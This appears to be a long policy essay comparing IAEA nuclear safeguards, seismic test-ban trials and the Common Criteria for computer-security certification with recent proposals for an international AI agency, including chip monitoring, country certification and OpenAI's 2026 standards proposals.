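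The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. It doesn't require the five states that qualify to accept inspections. They have opened selected facilities voluntarily, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA still inspects those facilities on that basis. In India, Israel and Pakistan, the IAEA inspects only particular items, as it did almost everywhere in the 1960s.

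A committee open to all IAEA members began work on the inspection rules in June 1970 and finished in March 1971, with forty-eight countries taking part. It produced a model for what the Agency calls a comprehensive safeguards agreement, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Negotiators could work that quickly partly because the Agency had nearly a decade of practical experience, and partly because both superpowers wanted strong rules that would apply mainly to other countries.

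The industrial countries without nuclear weapons wanted to protect their factories from disruption and spying. They won a rule that routine inspections would track the nuclear material rather than the equipment, and that inspectors would have access only at agreed "strategic points". Japan also proposed that the IAEA check only how each government controlled its material. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted that inspectors also make their own measurements, and Japan gave way.

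INFCIRC/153 requires every country under a comprehensive agreement to maintain a national system of accounting for its nuclear material. Some countries already had one. For many others, the international agreement came first and obliged them to create the domestic body whose figures the IAEA would check.

### Checking the accounts

A country begins by declaring all its nuclear material and describing the plants that hold it. It then reports every change. The Agency divides plants into material balance areas, zones for which operators measure everything that enters or leaves. Periodically the operator stops to measure the stock, and inspectors calculate:

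material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a storage facility starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 40 kg and ends the year with 109 kg. One kilogram is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, but it may also be stuck in a pipe, or it may never have existed if one of the scales was slightly wrong.

Inspectors compare the operator's records with the country's reports, count containers, and weigh and analyse a sample of them. They also put seals on containers and install cameras. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened the container since the last visit, so inspectors don't have to measure its contents again. They do have to remeasure if the seal is broken, although that doesn't prove theft.

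The Agency sets its goals using an amount of material and a time limit for detecting its loss. The amount, called a significant quantity, is roughly what a country would need for its first bomb, either 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium (uranium with a far higher share of the fissile isotope than is found in nature). The time limit, called the timeliness goal, is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium in fresh form, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need much more processing. In Fearon's terms, the Agency tries to keep the detection lag shorter than the time a cheat would need to make a weapon.

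### A 1% error in a large plant

The method is fairly easy to apply at an ordinary power reactor, where inspectors can count and identify fuel assemblies. It is much harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Inspectors cannot count the plutonium while it is in solution in the plant's tanks and pipes.

A plant that processes 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, 1% of it plutonium, handles 8,000 kg of plutonium annually. If the annual balance has a standard error of 1% of that throughput, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

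Inspectors could set an alarm threshold that would be exceeded by chance in only 5% of years without a diversion. If measurement errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 80 kg, that threshold would be 1.645 × 80 kg, or about 132 kg. If the operator diverted 8 kg (one "significant quantity", enough for a bomb), the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to about 6%. The operator would have to divert about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

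More frequent balances help detect sudden theft. In one month the plant handles about 667 kg, and a 1% error is 6.7 kg. An operator who took 8 kg in one month would set off the alarm about a third of the time. But someone who took the 8 kg evenly over a year would remove less than 0.7 kg a month and would again be very hard to detect. Twelve tests a year would also raise at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years without theft, if the monthly errors were independent.

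Better instruments reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. In 1967 ten IAEA inspectors followed ten tons of used fuel through a reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York, in the Agency's first trial of this kind. Fischer reports that the material they could not account for was less than 0.3% of the total. The same proportion of 8,000 kg would be up to 24 kg, or three significant quantities.

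Inspectors at large plants therefore don't rely on the material balance alone. They examine the design, ideally during construction while they can still see the pipes, to learn every route by which plutonium could leave. Instruments in the tanks record levels and densities continuously, and cameras and radiation detectors monitor the exits. Inspectors may work at the plant full time and analyse their own samples. Even if a diversion didn't show up in the balance, someone might still have to move a solution at an odd hour or carry a container past a camera. These measures give good grounds for confidence, but inspectors can't express that confidence as a single error rate the way they can for the balance.

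### How eight kilograms became the standard

The significant quantities are partly conventions, though they look like physical constants. Fischer traces them to a United Nations study of the mid-1960s. In 1977 the Agency's advisory group on safeguards estimated that a beginner would need about 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90% or more to make a bomb. The group's members served in a personal capacity, but the Director General consulted their governments before appointing them. Fischer says that in practice the group's advice reflected the policies of the countries most concerned.

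Critics have long thought the numbers too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and by the 1990s many people believed that a moderately advanced country could manage with less. Fischer notes that lower numbers might have raised the inspection rate in a country such as Iraq from twice a year to as often as once a month. They would also have increased costs everywhere and made the Agency's detection goals harder to meet. In the reprocessing example, halving the figure to 4 kg would make the 80 kg error equal to 20 significant quantities. A government that pays for inspections, or an agency that has to report whether it met its goals, therefore has a reason not to lower the figure.

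The Agency also applied the threshold to each reactor separately. Before the Gulf War, Iraq had more than 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, split between two reactors at the same research centre. Each reactor held less than the threshold, so the Agency visited twice a year. Fischer thought counting them separately made no political sense, since a country in a hurry would use everything it had. During the 1991 war, Iraq did plan to divert the fuel from both reactors just after an inspection and make a single bomb.

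### Euratom's separate inspectorate

In Western Europe, a regional body took on nuclear inspection before the IAEA did. In 1958 the United States agreed to supply nuclear technology to Euratom, an organisation formed by six countries, with Euratom's own inspectors checking for misuse. The IAEA's first Director General, Sterling Cole, protested to Eisenhower, and the American representative on the Agency's Board warned that the deal could bring about the end of the IAEA. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, feared that other regions would form their own organisations to avoid outside inspection.

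They lost the argument because Eisenhower and the State Department cared more about tying West Germany to its neighbours, and because Euratom already had a working system while the IAEA had none. The agreement promised only that Euratom's system would be "reasonably compatible" with the Agency's, and it kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s. It also prevented the Soviet Union from using the Agency to watch West Germany. Fischer considers this the most serious consequence, because it left Moscow with no incentive to help build up IAEA safeguards.

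The NPT reopened the question, because it required Euratom's members without nuclear weapons to give the IAEA access to all their peaceful nuclear material. They wanted Euratom to apply the safeguards and the IAEA to make only spot checks. The IAEA refused. Under the compromise signed in April 1973, both organisations inspect, but Euratom spends more days at each plant and the IAEA draws its own conclusions. Japan demanded nearly identical terms and got them, on condition that it create a national system as effective and independent as Euratom's. The IAEA's negotiators said the special terms rested on technical and organisational grounds. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction", because the real purpose was to get West Germany and Japan to ratify the treaty.

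For years, recognition added to the work it was meant to reduce, because the IAEA and Euratom each insisted on having their own inspector present for every task. One fuel factory in Europe received at least three times as much inspection as a similar one in Japan. In 1992 the two organisations adopted the rule "one job, one person", which allowed an inspector from either to perform a task while each kept the ability to reach an independent finding. IAEA inspection in the Euratom countries without nuclear weapons fell from about 3,000 person-days in 1991 to 1,200 in 1995, though about 700 of that reduction came from the closure of large plants. Even with similar rules and training, the two organisations took nearly two decades after the compromise to share their work efficiently.

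### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Israel had never trusted the inspections in Iraq, and in 1981 it bombed a French-built reactor there. Fischer thinks inspectors would have noticed if Iraq had tried to make a significant amount of plutonium in that reactor, but he concedes that Iraq was planning a bomb. Iraq pursued the bomb mostly by other means. After the 1991 Gulf War the Security Council gave the IAEA nearly unlimited access, and its inspectors uncovered a secret programme that had tried several ways to enrich uranium. By some estimates a similar effort would have cost an industrialised country more than $10 billion. Much of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre that IAEA inspectors had visited twice a year. An earth bank hid part of the site, and inspectors had no routine right to enter buildings that Iraq had not declared as nuclear.

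All the material Iraq had declared was there. The accounting had worked, but it covered only what a country chose to declare.

Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Board in July 1991 that finding a hidden programme would require intelligence about where to look, access to suspect sites at short notice, and the support of the Security Council. North Korea soon tested these requirements. In 1992 it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The Agency's chemical analysis pointed to several operations, and American satellite images showed two apparent waste stores that North Korea had not declared. When Blix demanded an inspection of the stores, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

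The Board reported the breach, but the Security Council only "invited" North Korea to comply. In October 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze on the country's plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors worth about $4 billion. The waste stores would stay closed to inspectors for at least five more years. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA had discovered within months that the declaration was false, but governments still had to decide what to do about it.

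In May 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can add to their comprehensive safeguards. It gives inspectors more information and lets them visit any building on a nuclear site, as well as certain factories that handle no nuclear material, such as those that make parts for enrichment plants. Several European governments had objected that this would expose commercial secrets and discriminate against countries without nuclear weapons, and the negotiating committee needed 55 meetings. Fischer observes more generally that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance when things went well and gave it a larger role after failures.

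Countries may still decline the protocol. At the end of 2020, 131 countries were applying both the protocol and comprehensive safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 72 of them, and it was still assessing whether the other 59 had undeclared material or activities. For 44 countries with comprehensive safeguards but no protocol in force, it could conclude only that the declared material remained in peaceful use.

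### The seismologists' trials

Rival governments can also develop a method together before any of them agrees to be bound by its results. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from Western, Soviet-bloc and neutral countries worked out how to detect underground nuclear explosions. A ban on such tests would depend on telling an explosion from an earthquake, and each country had its own instruments and ways of reading them.

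The group ran three large trials. In 1984 national stations exchanged simple measurements, such as the arrival time and strength of each signal, over the network that weather services used. In 1991 they also exchanged recordings of the waves, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed the combined data. The group could then see where analysts with the same recordings disagreed. The third trial began in 1995 and sent data continuously to one prototype centre near Washington. Negotiators drew on it for the monitoring system in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996.

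The group kept working after the political talks failed. Fischer recalls that the Soviet Union was ready in the 1970s to accept a limited number of inspections, but the United States suspended its part in the negotiations after the 1980 election and ended it in 1982. The scientists could continue because a trial did not commit their governments to anything. Seismology also made cooperation easier, because shock waves cross borders and a country can detect another's explosion from its own territory. The scientists' agreement on method gave the negotiators a working system to write into the treaty, but it could not make governments accept the ban. The treaty has still not entered into force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so.

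## Proposals for an AI agency on the IAEA model

The IAEA writes standards, inspects nuclear plants and helps countries obtain nuclear technology. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" often have only one of these jobs in mind. Some want inspectors in data centres. Others want a body that writes common tests, certifies countries, or gives access to powerful models to those who follow its rules. A body that only writes tests could start with voluntary participants, but inspectors need governments to let them in. The IAEA's members were slow to agree to inspections, and mostly supported them for facilities in other countries.

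Hassabis has pointed to the IAEA as a guide, according to the AI Frontiers essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

### Inspectors for data centres

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) stays closest to the IAEA model. Its proposed International AI Agency would do all three of the IAEA's jobs, but it would grow out of national regulation. Each government would first require developers to report any planned training run above about 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, protect the model from theft, and let independent evaluators test it before release. National institutes such as UK AISI would then compare their methods. Once they agreed on how to test for a particular danger and their governments wrote that procedure into law, it would be a standard in practice. Governments would settle risk thresholds at summits.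 Monitoring would follow, and then visits to data centres. This is roughly Hassabis's sequence, except that several national institutes develop the standard together and no country has to follow a US one.

The agency would do much of its monitoring remotely. For instance, an auditor could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, though the auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work. A similar check can show where a chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. Moving a chip 8,000 km away from the server checking it would delay its response by at least 53 milliseconds. (Belfield puts the delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China at a few microseconds, but light travels only about a kilometre in that time.) A fast response proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow response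 doesn't prove that it is far away, because the network may be slow.

If inspectors eventually visited the largest data centres, they could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips at one site and 1,000 of them are missing. Inspectors who pick 300 chips from the registry at random and try to locate them have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 are missing, the chance falls to about 26%, but 100 chips are of little use for a frontier training run.

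As a sanction, members of what Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. He takes the idea from the NPT, which restricts nuclear exports to countries without safeguards. He sees an advantage in including every major AI power, but thinks a club of American allies without China is more likely because of the general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to existing chip controls, and fears of Chinese espionage.

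### Certificates for countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check national regulators and leave them to oversee the laboratories. The organisation would write minimum standards and certify each country that applied them. The paper bases this design on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak rules against money laundering. In one version, national regulators would license AI companies, any model trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation's own staff would monitor a company only if the company's government asked, as a small country without evaluators might.

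Any country could join, though the founders might begin with a smaller group. The most advanced AI countries could have reserved seats on the board, as the leading nuclear countries do at the IAEA. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so it leaves out the danger of a government using AI to develop biological weapons, which *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) raises.

Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and might also refuse to sell them chips. In the stronger version, a country must write these restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Suppose a member has $100 billion a year of affected trade with other members and $5 billion with an uncertified country. If certification didn't require these laws, the member would be tempted to keep both and leave enforcement to others. The requirement means that keeping the $5 billion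 would put the $100 billion at risk. The incentive reverses if the uncertified country is the bigger market, and Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of one key state could start a cascade.

A customs officer can't tell by looking at a car which AI model helped to design it, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that governments would have to develop new ways to control software. A harder problem for testing is that the certifiers assess the regulator rather than the models. A regulator could follow every procedure, put little effort into eliciting the models' capabilities, and report low scores for its own country's models. The certifiers would have to repeat some tests to notice this, but they would normally have no access to the models.

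The paper, two of whose authors worked at Microsoft, offers some evidence that such regimes work. For example, civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous rise in traffic, though better aircraft must account for some of the drop.

### OpenAI's proposals of 2026

OpenAI has supported several of these ideas at different times. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman called the licensing of nuclear reactors "a great analogy" for AI (Kamel, *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, 2024). On 13 May 2026, just before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member. He said the body could resemble the IAEA and that governments could build it by linking CAISI with other countries' safety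 institutes (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026).

In June, the company followed with a framework for American law that would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory for the most capable models. But under a passage that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI could recommend mitigations but could not block a release. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further that month, writing that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary, as Gizmodo reported.

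In the *Financial Times* in July, Altman proposed a US-led forum in which government representatives and independent experts would set standards, analyse what models can do, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) noted that enforcement was unresolved, and that analysts at the Brookings Institution wanted the G7 to accept the industry's help only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. The penalty in Altman's plan is presumably loss of access, which gives the forum some bargaining power, but the companies it is meant to restrain own the technology it would withhold. The threat is also weaker against countries that can download a model nearly as good.

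OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which the company published on 21 September 2026, is more modest. It asks the United States to lead work on common technical standards and rules out using them as licences, compulsory reviews before release or approval requirements. Each government would decide whether to put them into law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three subjects for them:

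- how to measure progress towards AI that develops its own successors, and how much research inside a company already runs without people
- which automated research should trigger an immediate human review
- how to classify and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

The work would run through CAISI, national industry bodies and the safety institutes of ten named countries. China, which Lehane had included in May, isn't among them.

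OpenAI gives three reasons for common standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). National rules on evaluation and reporting are diverging, coordination is difficult when countries act separately, and expertise is unevenly spread. Shared standards would help align national rules and could spread expertise. They would do less for coordination, since governments would still be tempted to hide bad results. If hidden results came out, however, other governments could more easily recognise what they showed.

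Between May and September, OpenAI moved from proposing a body like the IAEA to proposing standards that no country has to adopt. It kept the larger aim, since it also promised in September to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Claims Journal reported that White House officials had already indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI. The September version may be what OpenAI thought Washington would accept. It would also burden the company less than a licence would.

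### UN staff in the laboratories

Gabriel Accascina, formerly of the UN Development Programme, complains that Britain and the United States can test frontier models before release while the other 191 countries in the UN can't. He wants the UN to set up a small permanent evaluation unit from bodies it already has, such as its computing centre. The unit would invite laboratories to extend their voluntary agreements with Britain and the United States to include it. Laboratories would face no sanction for refusing. They would take part to get a credential that more governments trusted.

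Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose something much larger. Governments would sign a general convention and then a protocol on safety, with an agency to set standards and monitor compliance. The protocol could sort AI by risk:

| Risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| Low | No international regulation |
| Higher | Licences under common safety standards |
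| Very high | Development only in a joint international laboratory |
| Extreme | Prohibition until safety measures are good enough |

This is unusually clear about what should follow from a bad result. But evaluators would have to agree on which row a model belonged in, and they could easily disagree if they elicited its capabilities differently.

### Chips as the nearest thing to uranium

Several nuclear policy specialists, some of whom CIRSD names, have argued against copying the IAEA. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues that treating AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons distorts the debate about regulation. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) accepts that nuclear safeguards give real confidence but expresses doubt that they suit AI. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, opposes global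 control of AI, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers the agency's tools one at a time, which is a better approach than accepting or rejecting the whole analogy.

IAEA inspectors monitor nuclear material, which they can weigh. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises the argument that AI is much harder to safeguard because it is intangible. Belfield replies that training a model is quite tangible. He thought a run in 2030 might need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power. Many steps in making advanced chips also depend on a single company, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

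AI Frontiers objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the nuclear analogy is a poor basis for policy. Belfield can partly answer this, because he would control only the most advanced chips, about one in 400,000 chips made.

Inspectors can count chips, but they would learn much less from this than from counting plutonium. A bomb contains the plutonium used to make it, so taking the plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original or any of the chips that trained it, so the chip registry would still balance after the theft of even the most dangerous model. The thief would also need far fewer chips to run the model than its developer needed to build it. Belfield would therefore require strong security at the laboratories, but in 2024 he believed that no company could reliably keep out criminal gangs or its own disloyal employees.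 Security also doesn't help when developers publish their weights, because anyone can then download them.

The amount of computation needed for a given ability also changes much faster than the amount of plutonium needed for a weapon. If better algorithms cut that computation by a factor of ten, a developer could do with 10<sup>25</sup> operations what used to take 10<sup>26</sup>, and would no longer have to report it under Belfield's limit. The agency could lower the limit, but only if it knew about the improvement, which the developer would want to keep secret. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators could estimate the improvement without seeing the algorithm, by comparing the computation that went into each model with its scores. This works for models that developers declare. Belfield accepts that his scheme would be much less attractive if algorithms improved greatly or if developers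 learned to spread training over many sites.

Large data centres are easy to find. One of Belfield's examples is a 960-megawatt campus beside a nuclear power station. But outsiders see little of what happens inside, as SiliconANGLE points out, and a data centre training a model may look much like one running a model for customers. Inspectors could therefore miss important activity, as they did at Tuwaitha in Iraq.

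### Whom the agency would inspect

Critics say the leading states agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree about the danger of AI. Digital Watch says there is no established path by which AI could destroy the world. Belfield answers that the main governments already regard frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that evaluations will supply evidence about the rest. He is probably right about the evidence, but a government convinced that AI is dangerous can still refuse to let foreigners inspect its laboratories.

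The nuclear powers all feared that other countries would get the bomb. Trager and colleagues observe that this gave the permanent members of the Security Council a common interest, which they lack over AI regulation. Accascina is more hopeful. He admits that neither the United States nor China shows much interest in opening its laboratories, but says that agreement looked just as unlikely in 1953, and that Washington and Moscow built the IAEA because they came to prefer that each could see what the other was doing. Fischer's history doesn't support that explanation, since both superpowers mainly wanted inspectors in other countries. An agency that followed the nuclear precedent would therefore inspect other countries but not the United States and China, where most frontier laboratories are.

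The two governments do share one fear about AI that resembles a fear about nuclear weapons. Trager and colleagues note that no great power wants small groups to threaten it with the help of openly available models. But acting on that fear would mean restricting the release of model weights, and Chinese developers in particular release theirs.

Chip suppliers have more leverage than nuclear suppliers had. A country that disliked American conditions in the 1960s could try the Soviet Union, whereas the companies that dominate advanced chips are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But chip suppliers have already used this leverage on China, which has been under American chip controls since October 2022 and has less to lose by refusing inspection. Belfield replies that his agreement would at least offer China a way to get chips again. Denying chips to the United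 States would be just as hard, since its allies would have to cut off the American companies that design and buy most of them. The sanction would work best on countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many advanced chips and had no effective frontier rules when Belfield wrote.

Countries without nuclear technology accepted inspection partly because they got reactors in return. Access to frontier models could be worth as much to them, and Washington has shown that it can withhold that access. Accascina relates that in June 2026, two weeks after an American order took Anthropic's most capable model offline, the Commerce Department restored access for about a hundred institutions, all of them American. A country that lost access might gladly join a body that guaranteed it. But direct deals could undercut the agency, as they undercut the IAEA's intended role as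 a supplier. AI companies already sell directly to users in most countries, and the agency would have nothing to offer unless governments stopped those sales or attached the agency's conditions to every one.

### Secrets and speed

An evaluator who records how a model designed a pathogen or broke into a bank has written something close to instructions, whereas a nuclear inspector can report that 8 kg of plutonium is missing without helping anyone build a bomb. Inspectors of AI would also learn commercial secrets, such as algorithms and ways of preparing data, almost all of which belong to private companies. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

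Trager and colleagues expect that secrets would leak if an international body examined the most advanced companies, which is a main reason they leave those companies to national regulators. Where the body still needs sensitive information, they would copy how the IAEA handled national intelligence after Iraq. A few staff would see the material under nondisclosure agreements, and governments could brief the director general in private. A country could also recommend a test without explaining why it was necessary, though Trager and colleagues accept that a recommendation taken on trust would persuade fewer governments.

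Belfield's remote checks on chips would leak very little information, but they can only show that a chip is in its place or that somebody has used it for training. Finding out whether the resulting model can design a pathogen requires testing the model itself. OpenAI argues in its June framework that the United States is well placed to shape global governance because its government has classified intelligence, secure computers and weapons expertise that no company can match. Those are good reasons to test models in America first, but they also make it hard to show other countries what the tests found.

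The IAEA took more than a decade to settle its model agreement for inspections. Belfield thought monitoring would be manageable because a new frontier generation would arrive only every year or two, but developers now replace their models within months. An agency that referred each breach to the Security Council would be far too slow, even if no member used its veto. The design from Trager and colleagues would allow a faster response than the others, since a national regulator can act on a dangerous model the same day. They also suggest that a private or public-private organisation could revise the standards faster than a treaty body.

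### How much each design would settle

The designs differ most in how many of the six points to be agreed they would leave to later negotiation.

| | Belfield | Trager and colleagues | Altman's forum, July | OpenAI's standards, September | Accascina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Institutes agree | Organisation decides | Forum decides | Frontier abilities and automated research | UN unit decides |
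| Threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> operations to report; summits set risk levels | 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a licence | Forum decides | Triggers for human review | Open |
| Method | Institutes agree | Common minimum, national detail | Forum decides | Common measurements | UN unit decides |
| Timing and access | Before training and before release | Before training | Open | No compulsory review | Before release, if laboratories agree |
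| Who sees results | Partner governments, probably the public in part | National regulators | Open | Shared incident reports | The UN |
| After a failure | National action; chip ban for countries | National penalties; trade ban for countries | Loss of access | Each government decides | No sanction |

Both Belfield and Trager et al. work out timing and penalties in some detail, and these are the points on which governments have the most to gain by cheating. Their thresholds are less helpful because they determine which models a regulator examines, and neither proposal sets a level of dangerous ability at which a model should stay off the market. Both thresholds count arithmetic operations, and one is a hundred times the other.

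None of the designs supplies a finished test either. Belfield expects the national institutes to develop one together, and OpenAI's September plan asks for much the same. An agency could enforce a method that the institutes had agreed on, but without an agreed method its inspectors could not tell whether a model had passed, even if they visited every data centre in the world.

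## National test standards that became international

At least two American test standards have become international. The Defense Department's criteria for secure computers led, after fifteen years, to an arrangement in which governments accept each other's certificates. The Food and Drug Administration's rules for laboratories led in about five years to an agreement to accept each other's data on chemicals. Other countries did more than copy the American texts. They first wrote rival standards for computer security, and they helped write the international version for chemical testing almost from the start.

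### The Orange Book and its rivals

In the 1970s the American armed forces wanted to keep files with different secrecy levels on the same computer, and needed to know which commercial operating systems could keep them apart. A centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) published criteria for this in August 1983, in a volume known as the Orange Book. Department of Defense (1985) reissued them as a formal standard. Products in the C classes let users control who could open their files. In the B classes, the system also had to label files by secrecy level and enforce rules that users couldn't override. Class A1 required mathematical verification of the design.

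Lipner, who reviewed the criteria before publication and worked with many of the people involved, describes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) how evaluators and companies read the same words differently. The criteria required controls over "named objects", a term the drafters understood from years of working together. But other people had to apply the criteria, and they argued with companies about whether a channel between two running programs counted as a named object. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries. A draft had mentioned IBM's product RACF as a candidate for class C2, but evaluators put it in C1, apparently because a new file could contain data left over from a deleted one. The drafters had removed all such examples before publication, so evaluators had no reference products to check their readings against.

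Customers also wanted less security than the NSA's centre had expected. Lipner's table lists 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, about five a year. Only 15 were for class B2 or higher, which the centre had considered most important.

The centre evaluated only American companies' products. Other countries responded with their own schemes, and companies that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain combined their criteria into a European set. The British Department of Trade and Industry's *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991) put that set into use for a provisional two years. Canada published its own criteria in early 1993. The closed American scheme had led to rival standards, as one would expect in a coordination game.

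### Merging the criteria

ISO began work on a common standard in 1990, but negotiations among many countries slowed progress, according to the official history in Common Criteria (1999). In June 1993 the seven government bodies behind the existing criteria, two of them American, began to merge the texts themselves. Their editorial board had two Americans and one member each from Britain, Canada, France and Germany, according to the *Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings*. They published a first version of the Common Criteria in January 1996, tried it on real products and revised it extensively. ISO then adopted the second version as ISO/IEC 15408, with mostly editorial changes.

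The countries had already begun to rely on each other's criteria in a limited way. In April 1996 the American standards institute NIST advised federal agencies that low-assurance products were acceptable under the American, Canadian or European criteria. NIST's *Common Criteria* (1998) reports that full equivalence was hard to establish, but that the three sets were similar enough for low-threat uses. Six of the seven bodies signed a recognition arrangement in October 1998.

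| Step | Date | Years since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | August 1983 | |
| European criteria | June 1991 | 7.8 |
| Start of the merger | June 1993 | 2.0 |
| First version of the Common Criteria | January 1996 | 2.6 |
| First recognition arrangement | October 1998 | 2.8 |
| Adoption by ISO | June 1999 | 0.7 |
| Wider recognition arrangement | May 2000 | 0.9 |
| Narrower recognition arrangement | September 2014 | 14.3 |

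The Europeans had a common text of their own only after nearly eight of the first fifteen years. After the seven bodies decided to work together, they took a little over five years to reach a recognition arrangement.

### Who does what under the Common Criteria

Users or manufacturers first write a protection profile, a list of security requirements for a type of product. A profile for firewalls might require them to block all traffic that the administrator hasn't allowed and to record every change to their settings. A manufacturer then writes a security target, which sets out the claims for its own product. In the simplest case, the manufacturer claims only that the product meets the profile.

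An evaluation assurance level shows how closely evaluators looked at a product. At EAL1, the lowest, they mostly test the product's functions from the outside. By EAL4 they also examine its design and some of its source code, and EAL7 requires mathematical proof. The level doesn't measure how much protection the product gives, so a simple device may reach a higher level than an operating system with hundreds of security features.

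Laboratories, usually commercial ones, do the evaluations, and the manufacturer normally pays. A laboratory needs accreditation for general competence and a licence from the national certifier, which may be a government agency or a private body with government backing. The certifier monitors the laboratory's work, reviews its report and issues the certificate. Other members of the arrangement accept that certificate without repeating the evaluation.

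Common Criteria (2000), the text of the wider arrangement, also contains rules for checking the certifiers. Existing members follow a new certifier through a trial case, and all must agree before its certificates count. They reassess each certifier at least every five years. A country can join without certifying anything and accept other members' certificates. Lipner counted 17 countries that conducted evaluations and nine more that accepted the results. Cyprus joined the second group in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025).

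The arrangement has no legal force. If two members can't settle a dispute about a certificate, either can refuse to recognise it, and any member can leave by writing to the others.

### Why recognition stopped at EAL4, then EAL2

In 2000 the members agreed to recognise certificates only up to EAL4. The common instructions for evaluators covered only the first four levels, so two laboratories working at EAL6 would have had no shared method. Higher levels also involve deeper study of the design and more skilful attacks. Several certifiers, including those of the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, belonged to intelligence agencies, which were probably reluctant to share their techniques. European governments made a separate agreement, and SOG-IS (2010) includes an annex on technical domains. In these narrow fields, such as smart cards, they recognise certificates at higher levels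 because a small group of specialists has worked out in detail how to attack the products.

A member may also decline a certificate for a product it is considering using to protect classified information, but only for that use. An earlier European agreement, SOG-IS (1999), contains the same exception. A government that relied on a foreign certificate for its most secret systems would be trusting another country's experts to have looked for every weakness and reported what they found. Even close allies preferred separate agreements for such systems.

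The members later lost confidence in part of what they had agreed to recognise. atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) argues that the committee running the arrangement had utterly failed to set a common, sufficiently high standard, and that some countries apparently no longer trusted others' certificates at levels they used to accept. atsec, a testing laboratory that opposed the proposed remedy, had an interest in the dispute. But the CCRA Management Committee's own *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) records that every member supported collaborative protection profiles, which governments, manufacturers and laboratories write together, as a way to get comparable and more repeatable results. Two countries objected to limiting recognition to EAL2 for products without such a profile.

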